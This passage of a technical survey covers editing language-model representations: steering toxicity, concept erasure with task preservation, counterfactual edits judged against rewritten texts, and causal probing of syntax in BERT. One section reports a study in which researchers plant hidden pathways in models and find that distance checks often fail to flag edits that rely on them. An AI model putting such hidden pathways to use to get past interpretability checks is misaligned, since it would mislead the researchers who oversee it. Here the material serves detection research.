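MidSteer's best setting lowers toxicity by 24%, compared with 9% for LEACE-Switch. But at strength 1, where the replacement should in theory be complete, toxicity is slightly higher than without the edit. A separate model gave the text the same helpfulness score, 0.117, before the edit and at strength 5, so the edit suppressed toxicity without replacing it with helpfulness.

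MidSteer had no advantage on Qwen2.5-14B. At best, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.265 without an edit to 0.245, while LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.244. The reflection lowered it to 0.239, but at a strength that also sharply reduced helpfulness.

Gaintseva and colleagues checked for side effects using prompts like "What is the history of mathematics?" about concepts unrelated to the edit. On Llama-2-7B-chat at strength 5, the average rating was 8.46 without an edit, 8.48 with MidSteer and 3.11 with the reflection. These ratings measure how relevant a text is to the concept, so a model could get its mathematics wrong and still score well. For MMLU, they compared the wording of the model's answers before and after the edit instead of counting correct answers. A score of 1 means no change. At strength 5, MidSteer scored 0.94 and LEACE-Switch 0.95.

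They tested the replacement of violence with peace on SDXL. The table shows the main results at strength 5.

| Edit | Violence | Peace | Four other concepts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 0 |
| Reflection | 20.8 | 96.5 | 50.4 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 28.2 | 54.5 | 51.7 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer | 6.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 134.6 |

MidSteer removes the most violence, but it also changes the pictures most, and the reflection gets a slightly higher peace score. The CLIP scores in the paper's appendix, which are on a different scale, rank the edits differently. For prompts about violence, all three edits lower the violence score from 61.1 to between 51.9 and 52.8. MidSteer raises the peace score from 48.0 to 73.5, the reflection raises it to 64.3, and LEACE-Switch raises it to 56.9.

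Anger, one of the four other concepts, overlaps with violence. At strength 5, MidSteer changed pictures of anger more than the other edits did, with an FID of 168, compared with 141 for the reflection and 106 for LEACE-Switch. The pictures' score for peace rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

### How small is the disturbance?

MidSteer makes the smallest average squared change of any affine edit that meets its condition. Unlike the corresponding results for the mean shift and MiMiC, this result doesn't cover nonlinear functions. The size of the change depends on how accurately the edit identifies which vectors contain the source concept, and MidSteer uses a linear estimate. If that estimate explains half the variation in the label and a nonlinear one explains all of it, an edit based on the nonlinear estimate could meet the same condition with half the average squared change.

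The edit also requires the concept to be linearly detectable in the layer. If the source items have the same mean as everything else, σ₁ is zero and the formula divides by zero. If σ₁ is small but not zero, the edit can move vectors too far. For example, if σ₁ has length 0.1 and σ₂ has length 1 and is perpendicular to σ₁, the edit moves a unit vector in the direction of σ₁ by about 10.

A small average distance between vectors doesn't guarantee a small change in the output, because later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. The evidence on outputs comes from automatic judges. Gaintseva and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rescore the object replacements on Llama-2-7B-chat, and the three methods ranked in the same order as under the original judge, a Llama model. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but people might still rank the methods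 differently.

Gaintseva and colleagues don't compare MidSteer with MiMiC or a plain mean shift, either in the main tests or in the appendices. They say MiMiC has a different objective because it matches whole distributions. But an engineer who wants less toxic text could use either MidSteer or MiMiC, and a mean shift with a gate would also leave motorcycles and legislators mostly alone. Without a direct comparison, it's unclear how much MidSteer improves on a gated mean shift.

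Incidental differences between the classes also remain a problem, because MidSteer moves vectors along σ₂ − σ₁, which includes every average difference between the two concepts in the data. If the helpful examples are less political than the toxic ones, the edit makes a toxic vector less political. Leaving a particular property unchanged requires an explicit condition for that property.

### Protecting a chosen task

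Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add such a condition to erasure. Their method, SPLINCE, removes the cross-covariance with an unwanted concept, σ_c, and preserves the cross-covariance with a task, σ_y:

Aσ_c = 0 and Aσ_y = σ_y

In a classifier of biographies, for example, the concept could be gender and the task could be predicting the profession.

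For whitened data, the argument used for MidSteer gives the solution. Each row of D now has to meet two conditions, and being at right angles to σ_y is one of them. Let r be the part of σ_c at right angles to σ_y. The smallest edit is

f(h) = h − σ_c(r·h)/‖r‖²

In a two-dimensional example, the concept's cross-covariance with the representation is σ_c = (1, 0) and the task's is σ_y = (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, which shortens σ_y to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE maps (h₁, h₂) to (0.75h₂, h₂), which sends σ_c to zero and leaves σ_y unchanged.

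*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the length of σ_y would be a weaker condition. An edit that turned (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1) would keep the length at 1, but a later layer that had learned to read the task from the original direction would receive a weaker signal.

Protecting the task requires a larger edit when the concept and the task are more closely aligned. In whitened data, the average squared change is 1/sin²θ, where θ is the angle between σ_c and σ_y. At 90° this is 1, the same as for LEACE. At 45° it is 2, and at 10° it is about 33. If the two vectors are parallel, no edit can remove one and keep the other.

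SPLINCE retains no more information than LEACE. In the example, both keep h₂ and discard everything else, but SPLINCE also writes a copy of h₂, scaled by 0.75, into the first coordinate. A linear classifier trained on the edited vectors could learn the same adjustment. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to the same predictions if the final linear layer is refitted without regularisation. The difference matters when a penalty on large weights restricts the new layer, or when the later layers stay frozen, as they do in a language model.

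Holstege and colleagues apply SPLINCE to Llama models to separate stereotyped gender from factual gender. A word like "nurse" carries a stereotype, whereas "aunt" states a fact the model needs to choose the right pronoun. They also report failures when editing middle layers. SPLINCE's guarantee covers only linear relationships in the edited layer, and the layers after it are nonlinear.

The same kind of condition could fix MidSteer's behaviour when source and target overlap. Requiring Aσ₂ = σ₂ replaces σ₁·h/‖σ₁‖² in its formula with r·h/‖r‖², where r is the part of σ₁ at right angles to σ₂. In the earlier example with σ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the source would still move to (0.6, 0.8), and a target vector there would stay in place. The average squared change would rise from 0.8 to 1.25, and the matrix would again be singular. Gaintseva and colleagues discuss SPLINCE as related work but don't test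 this combination.

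## Is an edited representation what the model would have computed for the counterfactual text?

The edits described so far make one class of hidden representations resemble another. A true counterfactual has to meet a stricter standard. If we rewrite a man's biography to be about a woman, the edited vector for the original text should be close to the vector the network computes for the rewritten text. An edit can reproduce the target class as a whole exactly and still give every individual the wrong vector.

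Suppose the source class has the values 1 and 2, and the target class has 3 and 4. Sending 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 reproduces the target class with an average squared change of 4. Sending 1 to 4 and 2 to 3 also reproduces it, with an average of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Optimal transport chooses the first pairing because its average change is smaller, but the two sets of values alone don't determine which pairing is right.

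### Choosing among the pairings

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, treat every coupling between two classes as a possible set of counterfactuals. There can be infinitely many such couplings. One of them pairs each source individual with a random member of the target class. It matches the class distributions exactly, but the counterfactual doesn't depend on the individual.

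They recommend optimal transport because computers can find it and because it keeps each individual as similar as possible, which fits the philosopher David Lewis's view that counterfactuals concern the most similar possible world. Matching the target distribution also avoids the common mistake of changing only the gender in a table of personal data, which can turn a typical man into a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. For a single measurement like height, optimal transport preserves rank, so a man taller than 90% of men becomes a woman taller than 90% of women.

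Similarity can justify preferring one pairing without being evidence that the pairing is true. De Lara and colleagues also show that optimal transport gives the causal answer under certain causal models, including linear additive ones. In the simplest case, the representation is h = az + u, where z is 0 for the source class and 1 for the target class, and u stands for everything else about the text. If u is independent of the class, the target distribution is the source distribution shifted by a. The optimal transport map then adds a to every source vector, which gives the true counterfactual.

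In Bios, u is related to the class because men and women have different professions. In the earlier example, where 80 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, any edit that fully matches the men's distribution to the women's has to turn 60 of the 80 male surgeons into nurses. But rewriting a surgeon's biography to be about a woman doesn't change the profession.

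The error arises because transport uses the women's actual biographies as its target. The correct target is the distribution that the men's biographies would have if their gender were different, which we usually can't observe. The women's biographies are a good substitute if every difference between the classes that affects the representation results from the class itself. Whether they are also depends on the question. If we asked what career a man would have had if he had been born a woman, a change of profession could be part of the answer.

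### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's theory defines counterfactuals using a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from background "noise" variables. Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise from what we observed.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the class with the new class.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the other variables from the new class and the inferred noise.

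For the values above, let the noise u be 1 or 2, and let h = u in the source class and h = u + 2 in the target class. If we observe a source value of 1, then u is 1 and the counterfactual is 3. If instead h = 5 − u in the target class, the counterfactual is 4. Both models produce exactly the same classes. Even an experiment that assigned the class at random couldn't distinguish them, because we would see only one of the two values for each individual.

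Often several values of the noise fit the observation, so the answer is a distribution instead of a single value. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) apply optimal transport to this distribution of noise values in *Transporting the Past*. They study "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which all the equations stay the same and the changed outcome results from different background conditions.

Text has an advantage over most subjects of causal research. If someone can write the counterfactual version, we can run it through the same network and see what the network computes.

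### Predicting the part that changes

Lemberger and Saillenfest built their edit to fit Pearl's definition. With two classes, they divide a vector into h∥, the part along the difference between the class means, and h⊥, everything at right angles to it. The means of h⊥ are the same in both classes, so it linearly guards the class. The edit keeps h⊥ and replaces h∥ with a prediction:

new h∥ = Wh⊥ + b

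W and b come from a linear regression of h∥ on h⊥, fitted only to texts of the target class.

For example, suppose that h has two entries, that h⊥ averages zero in both classes, and that the regressions are:

- source class: h∥ = −1 + 0.2h⊥
- target class: h∥ = 3 + 0.5h⊥

The regression gives a source vector with h∥ = 0 and h⊥ = 4 a new h∥ of 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. It also gives 5 to a source vector with h∥ = −2 and h⊥ = 4. The mean shift would add 4 to each h∥, giving 4 and 2. So the regression accounts for how the two parts are related in the target class, but it discards each vector's original h∥.

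The link to Pearl comes from a causal model of the vectors. Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that the vectors in each class are Gaussian and that h⊥ has the same mean and covariance in every class. For Gaussian vectors, the expected value of one part given another is always linear, so for each class z we can write

h∥ = W_z h⊥ + b_z + e_z

where the noise e_z averages zero. They also give each class its own noise, independent of the others. Abduction then reveals h⊥ and the source noise but nothing about the target noise. Action sets the class to the target. Prediction leaves h⊥ alone and gives h∥ = Wh⊥ + b plus the unknown target noise. Since that noise averages zero, the expected counterfactual is exactly the regression's prediction.

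The counterfactuals depend heavily on the assumption of separate noise. If the classes shared the same noise, an individual's deviation from the source regression would carry over to its counterfactual. In the example, the source regression predicts −0.2 when h⊥ = 4, so the two vectors deviate from it by 0.2 and −1.8. If the noise were equally spread in both classes, their counterfactuals would be 5.2 and 3.2 instead of both being 5. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject this version because no theory of how people write texts justifies tying the position of each counterfactual to that of the original. But both versions fit the two classes equally well, just as both pairings did for the values 1 and 2.

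The model makes two more assumptions that are easy to violate. It assumes that changing the class leaves h⊥ unchanged for each text, not just on average. It also assumes that the class and the rest of the text have no common cause, so it can't separate gender from a correlated profession.

### Tests against rewritten texts

Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the edit on EEEC+, an extension of a dataset by Feder and colleagues. EEEC+ contains 40,000 two-sentence texts that a program assembled from templates. Each text describes a person's mood and signals the person's gender and race through a first name and pronouns. Because the texts come from templates, the program can produce exact counterfactuals, for example by replacing "Heidi" and "her" with "Hugh" and "him".

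BERT computed a vector for each text, and a logistic regression predicted one of five moods from the vector. In the balanced training data, mood was unrelated to gender and race. In the biased training data, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others were about women (or, in the experiment on race, about African Americans). The test texts were always balanced.

Each distance in the table compares two sets of mood probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, averaged over the test texts, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the maximum.

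| | Gender, balanced | Gender, biased | Race, balanced | Race, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mood predicted for edited vector and rewritten text | 82.7% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 73.9% |
| Same gender or race predicted for both | 93.9% | 95.0% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| Distance between edited vector and rewritten text | 0.158 | 0.237 | 0.161 | 0.228 |
| True effect: distance between original and rewritten text | 0.159 | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
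| Estimated effect: distance between original and edited vector | 0.013 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.211 |

The edit clearly changes the gender or race that a classifier detects, but it predicts the response to the rewritten text much less well. After balanced training, the edited vector's mood probabilities are about as far from the rewritten text's as the original vector's are (0.158 against 0.159 for gender). After biased training, the edited vector is a slightly worse approximation on average than the original.

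The estimated effects are near zero after balanced training because the edit for gender changes the vector in only one direction, and that direction doesn't help a mood classifier when mood and gender are unrelated in its training data. Moving the vector along it therefore hardly changes the prediction. The true effect is larger because a new name and pronouns also change the vector in other directions.

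An average effect of 0.159 doesn't mean the balanced classifier is biased, because the measure ignores the direction of each change. If the predicted probability of joy rose by 0.16 for half the texts and fell by 0.16 for the other half, the average effect would be 0.16 instead of zero. The classifier may react to any change of name, and replacing one woman's name with another's would show how much of the 0.159 comes from this.

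After biased training, the estimated effects are closer to the true ones, but too large by 24% for gender and 10% for race. Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of badly matched texts causes these overestimates. When they kept only the texts whose edited vectors best matched the rewritten texts, the correlation between the estimated and true effects of gender was above 0.75 with up to 66% of the texts kept, and above 0.5 with up to 91%. However, selecting the best matches makes a high correlation more likely, and an analyst without the rewritten texts couldn't select them.

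### Restaurant reviews

The second test used *CEBaB* (2022), a dataset by Eldar Abraham and colleagues. It contains 2,299 restaurant reviews and versions of them in which people changed what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. This test is harder than the one on EEEC+ because the dataset is smaller and an opinion about the service doesn't depend on one or two replaceable words. A linear classifier predicted each review's rating from one to five stars.

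The table shows the average change in the predicted rating when an aspect changes from negative to positive or to "unknown".

| Aspect | Negative to positive: rewritten | Negative to positive: edited | Negative to unknown: rewritten | Negative to unknown: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
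| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The edits get the sign of every effect right. Among changes from negative to positive, food has the largest effect whether it is estimated from the edits or from human-edited reviews. But the edits overestimate the effect of this change by 17% for food and 49% for service. Confounding is a likely reason. Restaurants with good service probably tend to have good food too, so a service edit fitted to whole reviews would improve both, while the human editors changed only the service.

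Averages can also hide errors on individual reviews. Lemberger and Saillenfest therefore compared the change their edit caused in the five rating probabilities with the change caused by the rewritten review. They used cosine distance, which is 0 if the two changes have the same direction and about 1 if they are unrelated. Their edit scored 0.87, compared with 1.00 for random guesses and 0.83 for a simple alternative that uses another real review with the desired combination of opinions. The edit was better at estimating the size of the change, with an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the alternative and 0.67 for random guesses. So an analyst can learn roughly how strongly a classifier responds to an aspect, but not much about how its prediction for a particular review would change.

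### Finding a classifier's biased errors

Lemberger and Saillenfest also used the edit to look for biased errors on Bios. They searched for biographies that a profession classifier gets wrong with the original vector but right after the edit changes the gender. Of the men's biographies that it correctly labelled "interior designer" after the edit, it had labelled 38% "architect" before. Of the men's biographies that it correctly labelled "paralegal" after the edit, it had labelled 33% "attorney". Of the women's biographies that it correctly labelled "surgeon" after the edit, it had labelled 11% "physician".

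De-Arteaga and colleagues, who created Bios, had done a similar analysis by swapping the gendered words in the texts. Editing the representations recovered eight of the ten pairs of professions they had reported. This is encouraging, but the swapped texts aren't true counterfactuals because, as Lemberger and Saillenfest note, swapping the gendered words leaves everything else that is correlated with gender unchanged. The edit may instead change too much, since it can also move a man's vector towards professions more common among women. That could correct the label "architect" even if the classifier ignored gender.

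### States the network never produces

An edit can also produce a vector that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the vectors of a class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Each coordinate is within its usual range, so a limit on each neuron's values, like the one AcT uses, wouldn't prevent this.

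Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of means, produced vectors in real language models unlike those from natural inputs. This doesn't always matter, because later layers may ignore the directions in which a vector is unusual. The danger is that the vector activates what the researchers call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs.

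They demonstrate this with a tiny network of three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns a vector to class A if the sum of the three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
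| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B vector after the mean shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B vector after the mean shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The mean shift makes the network classify both B vectors as A, but it does so for the first vector only through u₃, which is zero for every natural vector. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had used the network's normal way of recognising class A.

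Matching the whole distribution would avoid this, because a map that sent each B vector to a real A vector would activate only u₁ and u₂. Moving vectors to the mean of class A wouldn't be safe, though. All three units are zero at that mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the network assigns it to class B.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value to the example, the first edited vector still produced class A if the context value was below 0.75. Above 0.75 it produced the third class, which a natural vector wouldn't do for any context value below 1. Testing an edit on a few prompts could easily miss this effect.

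### Does distance reveal the problem?

One plausible way to check an edit is to measure how far the edited vector is from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this method in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then used edits to try to change the model's choice between "he" and "she" or between a singular and a plural verb. They switched the planted pathway off to see whether a successful edit had depended on it.

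Distance was a poor way to detect edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored it by how often it was greater for such an edit than for one that succeeded normally, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural vectors scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that edits using a planted pathway tended to look more natural. This is possibly because the pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while the normal route often needs a larger one.

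Their alternative reruns the model while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First moving the later activity closer to natural examples raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those tests, but not for pronouns on Qwen2.5-7B.

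Searching for the most effective edit makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction along which copying one input's component into another input's representation changes the output as intended. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly 100% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

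The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits relied heavily on neurons with values outside their usual ranges, and at most 0.8% did for any of the standard methods. The same check had detected 80 to 94% of the edits that depended on planted pathways of this kind. But it detected at most 2.6% of the edits that depended on an unusual combination of normal values, so it could have missed real pathways of that sort. These experiments also changed only one answer at one position in the text, whereas steering a chatbot repeats the edit at every token.

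### Keeping edits close to natural representations

As one remedy, Grant and colleagues train the edit with an added penalty for the distance between the edited vector and the average of natural vectors that have the desired properties. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. It also helped the edits work on classes that weren't used to fit them. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

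Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead limit the strength of the mean shift separately for each vector. They choose the largest α for which h + αδ stays within the range that contains 95% of target examples, as measured by Mahalanobis distance (the number of standard deviations from the mean, adjusted for correlations between coordinates). If no α brings the vector into that range, they choose the one that brings it closest.

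Suppose the target class has mean 5 and standard deviation 1 on a single coordinate, and δ is 5. The range ends at about 6.96. A vector at 1 gets a strength of 1.19 and a vector at 4 gets 0.59, so both end up at 6.96. Each edited vector passes the test, but as a group they don't resemble the target class, because they all lie at its far edge. The real method has the same tendency in more dimensions. It also checks only the main directions, which account for 40% of the variance.

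Vogels and colleagues compared this method with a mean shift of fixed strength on three open-ended writing tasks and six models. Their main score is the share of unwanted answers that an edit corrects, which is negative if the edit makes the answers worse overall. Averaged over the models, their method scored 0.55 and the mean shift at strength 1 scored 0.32. Their method's perplexity was slightly higher, 4.7 compared with 4.3. A third method, MERA, sets the strength with a linear probe and has no such limit. It scored 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7, and some of its text collapsed into repeated fragments. The limit therefore seems to prevent the worst failures, but it doesn't make text more natural than a modest fixed shift.

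Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, repair the vector after the edit. They trained a diffusion model, the kind image generators use, on one billion hidden representations from ordinary web text. They mix the edited vector with an equal proportion of random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This brings the vector closer to natural ones while keeping much of the edit's effect. Adding more noise would correct more errors but preserve less of the edited vector.

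On Llama-8B, the repair made the text more fluent at the same concept strength, both for 500 randomly chosen features and for three personality traits. In one example, an edit meant to make the model write about scientific testing methods made it repeat "the determination of the method for" when used without the repair. With the repair, the model wrote a normal sentence about the topic.

Neither remedy checks whether the edited vector is the right one for the individual text. The diffusion model learned what single-token vectors generally look like, without seeing the surrounding text or any label. An edited vector can therefore look natural but match someone else's biography, as it would if we paired men and women at random. The true counterfactual vector could also be unusual, because people might rarely write the counterfactual text. A method that favours typical vectors would then move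 the edit away from the correct one.

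## What do the edits show about what a model encodes and uses?

A hidden representation can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. If a probe can tell from a model's vectors whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the later layers may or may not use that information to choose between "is" and "are". The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe for parts of speech can succeed by detecting how common a word is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's representations into separate features and concludes that many of the features a probe relies on have little influence on the model's behaviour.

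Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a piece of information by editing the representation to change that information and checking whether the output changes. Turning the edited vector back into text can also help show what the information consists of.

### Flipping what the probes find

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause is "the officers love". The verb "is" lies outside it, so it agrees with "skater". A model that placed this verb inside the clause would match it to "officers" and choose "are".

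AlterRep first uses INLP to find eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then splits the verb's vector into components along these directions and a remainder. To encode "inside", it gives every component the sign that INLP's classifiers associate with "inside", multiplies the components by a strength α and leaves the remainder unchanged. It uses the opposite signs to encode "outside".

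Suppose the only two such directions are the first two coordinates, and positive values mean "inside". With α = 1, the edit changes the vector (2, −1, 5) to (2, 1, 5) for "inside" and (−2, −1, 5) for "outside". The main experiments used α = 4, which gives (8, 4, 5) and (−8, −4, 5), so these edits are far from minimal. The researchers report similar trends at other values of α.

They hid the verb, edited its vector at one layer of BERT-base, and measured the probability of the wrong verb relative to the right one. In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, this probability was 8% before the edit. Making the vector encode "inside" raised it by up to 14 points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. Making it encode "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, encoding "outside"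 lowered it by up to 16 points.

The edit had no significant effect where none was expected, such as in sentences without a relative clause. Edits along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions fitted to one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT represents these clauses partly as a general category.

Probes could find the clause boundaries at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. The probe results alone would have given no reason to single out those layers.

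### Changing the structure of a sentence

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited a sentence's whole grammatical structure, using ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

A parse tree represents such a structure by linking the words that belong together. One type of probe predicted each word's depth in the tree, and another predicted the number of links between each pair of words. To make an edit, the researchers chose one of the two readings and adjusted the sentence's vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched that reading as closely as possible. The procedure started from the original vectors but did not penalize moving far from them.

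Editing representations towards the "were" reading with the best distance probe made a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words more likely to choose a plural verb. The increase was significant at layers including 6 to 14. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although this probe also predicted syntax trees well.

The researchers then tried a BERT model trained to answer questions, such as who was desperate in "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge." The effects were small and depended more on the choice of layer than on the reading. They suggested that this model might not use the structure, but noted that the result couldn't prove it.

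### What a null result can mean

One reason for a null result is that the vector contains the same information twice. Suppose it has two identical entries, (a, a), and the probe reads the second while the model reads the first. An edit guided by the probe changes only the second entry, and the model's answer stays the same. (A mean shift would change both entries, because the class means would differ in both.)

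*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) found evidence of such duplication. In a BERT trained on question answering, the first half of each vector contained an estimated 2.7 nats of information about a word's depth in the syntax tree. The second half contained 2.8, and so did the whole vector. If the halves had held separate information, the whole vector would have contained about 5.5.

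They therefore hid a random part of the vector at each training step, so that the probe had to learn to use every copy. Edits guided by these "dropout probes" clearly changed the question-answering model's answers in the predicted direction. The dropout probes were worse at predicting trees, so this is another case in which the more accurate probe was less useful for editing. Training the probes for longer also helped, so duplication may not fully explain the earlier null result. When they edited the vectors towards the correct reading of difficult sentences, the model answered more questions correctly.

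Edits still had almost no effect on two further models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and never shifted their predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. These models may not use sentence structure, or they may have been too confident for the edits to matter, since both answered "yes, it follows" to every ambiguous sentence in the test. In a separate test, one model already scored 99%, so an edit towards the correct structure could barely improve its score.

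The edit can also fail to change the property fully, or change something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with separately trained probes. Completeness is how closely the probe's output after the edit matches the intended value, and selectivity is how little the output for another property changes. They edited whether a subject was singular or plural in BERT, and the other property was the number of a different noun just before the verb. These are the scores at the last layer, where 1 is perfect:

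| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gradient edit (one version) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, and gradient edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. If the same holds for relative clauses, AlterRep's null result in the last layers is probably genuine. BERT may have already determined the verb's number by then. The null result in the earliest layers is less certain.

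Selectivity matters for positive results too. At 0.72, some of an edit's effect on the output could come from the other noun.

INLP scores much lower on completeness than AlterRep, although both use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the goal of erasure is the problem, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The probes were trained on real sentences, so they may be unreliable on a vector with number erased.

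A null result may also mean that one direction isn't enough. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that editing one direction worked in the model Chameleon-7B. In part of another model, BAGEL, a probe could decode the information, but editing one or several directions had no selective effect. According to the study, this is because BAGEL's general abilities depend on the same directions.

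### Turning an edited vector back into text

These experiments show whether a chosen property affects the output. They don't show what else the edit changed. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, made the changes readable by turning edited vectors into text. They used Vec2Text, a method that John Morris and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). For a biography from Bios, the procedure is as follows:

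1. GTR-base, a text encoder, computes a vector for each token in its last layer, and the average becomes the biography's vector.
2. An edit changes the gender in this vector.
3. A language model, the inverter, writes a first guess at the text that would have produced the edited vector.
4. The encoder computes the guess's own vector.
5. A second language model, the corrector, receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.

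Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the two vectors are close enough or the computing budget runs out. Avitan and colleagues trained the inverter on passages of 64 tokens and then on biographies.

They compared LEACE, which erases gender, with MiMiC, which matches the other gender's mean and covariance, and with a stronger version called MiMiC+:

MiMiC+(h) = MiMiC(h) + α(μₜ − μₛ), with α = 2

If the source class is N(0, 1) and the target class is N(3, 4), MiMiC moves the source mean to 3, and MiMiC+ moves it to 9. MiMiC+ therefore exaggerates the difference between the classes and no longer matches the target class. This example reverses the order in which the paper subtracts the means, because the printed order would push the vectors back towards the source class, which doesn't fit the results.

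Annotators judged 100 pairs of original and rewritten biographies for each edit and direction. The table gives the percentage of rewrites they took to be about a man or a woman, and the percentage of pairs in which they found one version more readable. The remaining pairs were ties.

| Original about | Edit | Read as male | Read as female | Unclear | Original more readable | Rewrite more readable |
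|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | MiMiC | 82 | 17 | 1 | 71 | 21 |
| A woman | MiMiC+ | 84 | 16 | 0 | 76 | 14 |
| A woman | LEACE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 55 | 16 |
| A man | MiMiC | 9 | 86 | 5 | 41 | 44 |
| A man | MiMiC+ | 9 | 88 | 3 | 41 | 46 |
| A man | LEACE | 64 | 32 | 4 | 52 | 28 |

MiMiC changes the perceived gender in most cases, and MiMiC+ does so only two percentage points more often. Even a perfect edit might not score 100%, because annotators read between 3% and 12% of the original biographies as being about the other gender.

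After LEACE, about two thirds of the rewrites are about men, whichever gender the original had. This is consistent with successful erasure, where the vector no longer indicates the person's gender but the inverter still has to generate a pronoun because English biographies usually need one. One rewrite refers to someone who advises businesses as "she" and then as "Mr. Robinson".

Avitan and colleagues report a significant loss of readability only for the two female-to-male switches. However, they tested whether annotators preferred the original in more than half of all pairs, so every tie counted against the original. With ties excluded, annotators also clearly preferred the original to the LEACE version, by 55 to 16 and 52 to 28. Agreement between annotators on readability was only fair.

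### Which words changed

The researchers then looked for the words whose frequency changed most, using about 14,500 short biographies. For each word, they calculated

log (share of words in the edited rewrites / share of words in the unedited reconstructions)

An unedited reconstruction is the text the inverter generates from the original vector. A word that is four times as common after the edit scores log 4, or about 1.39.

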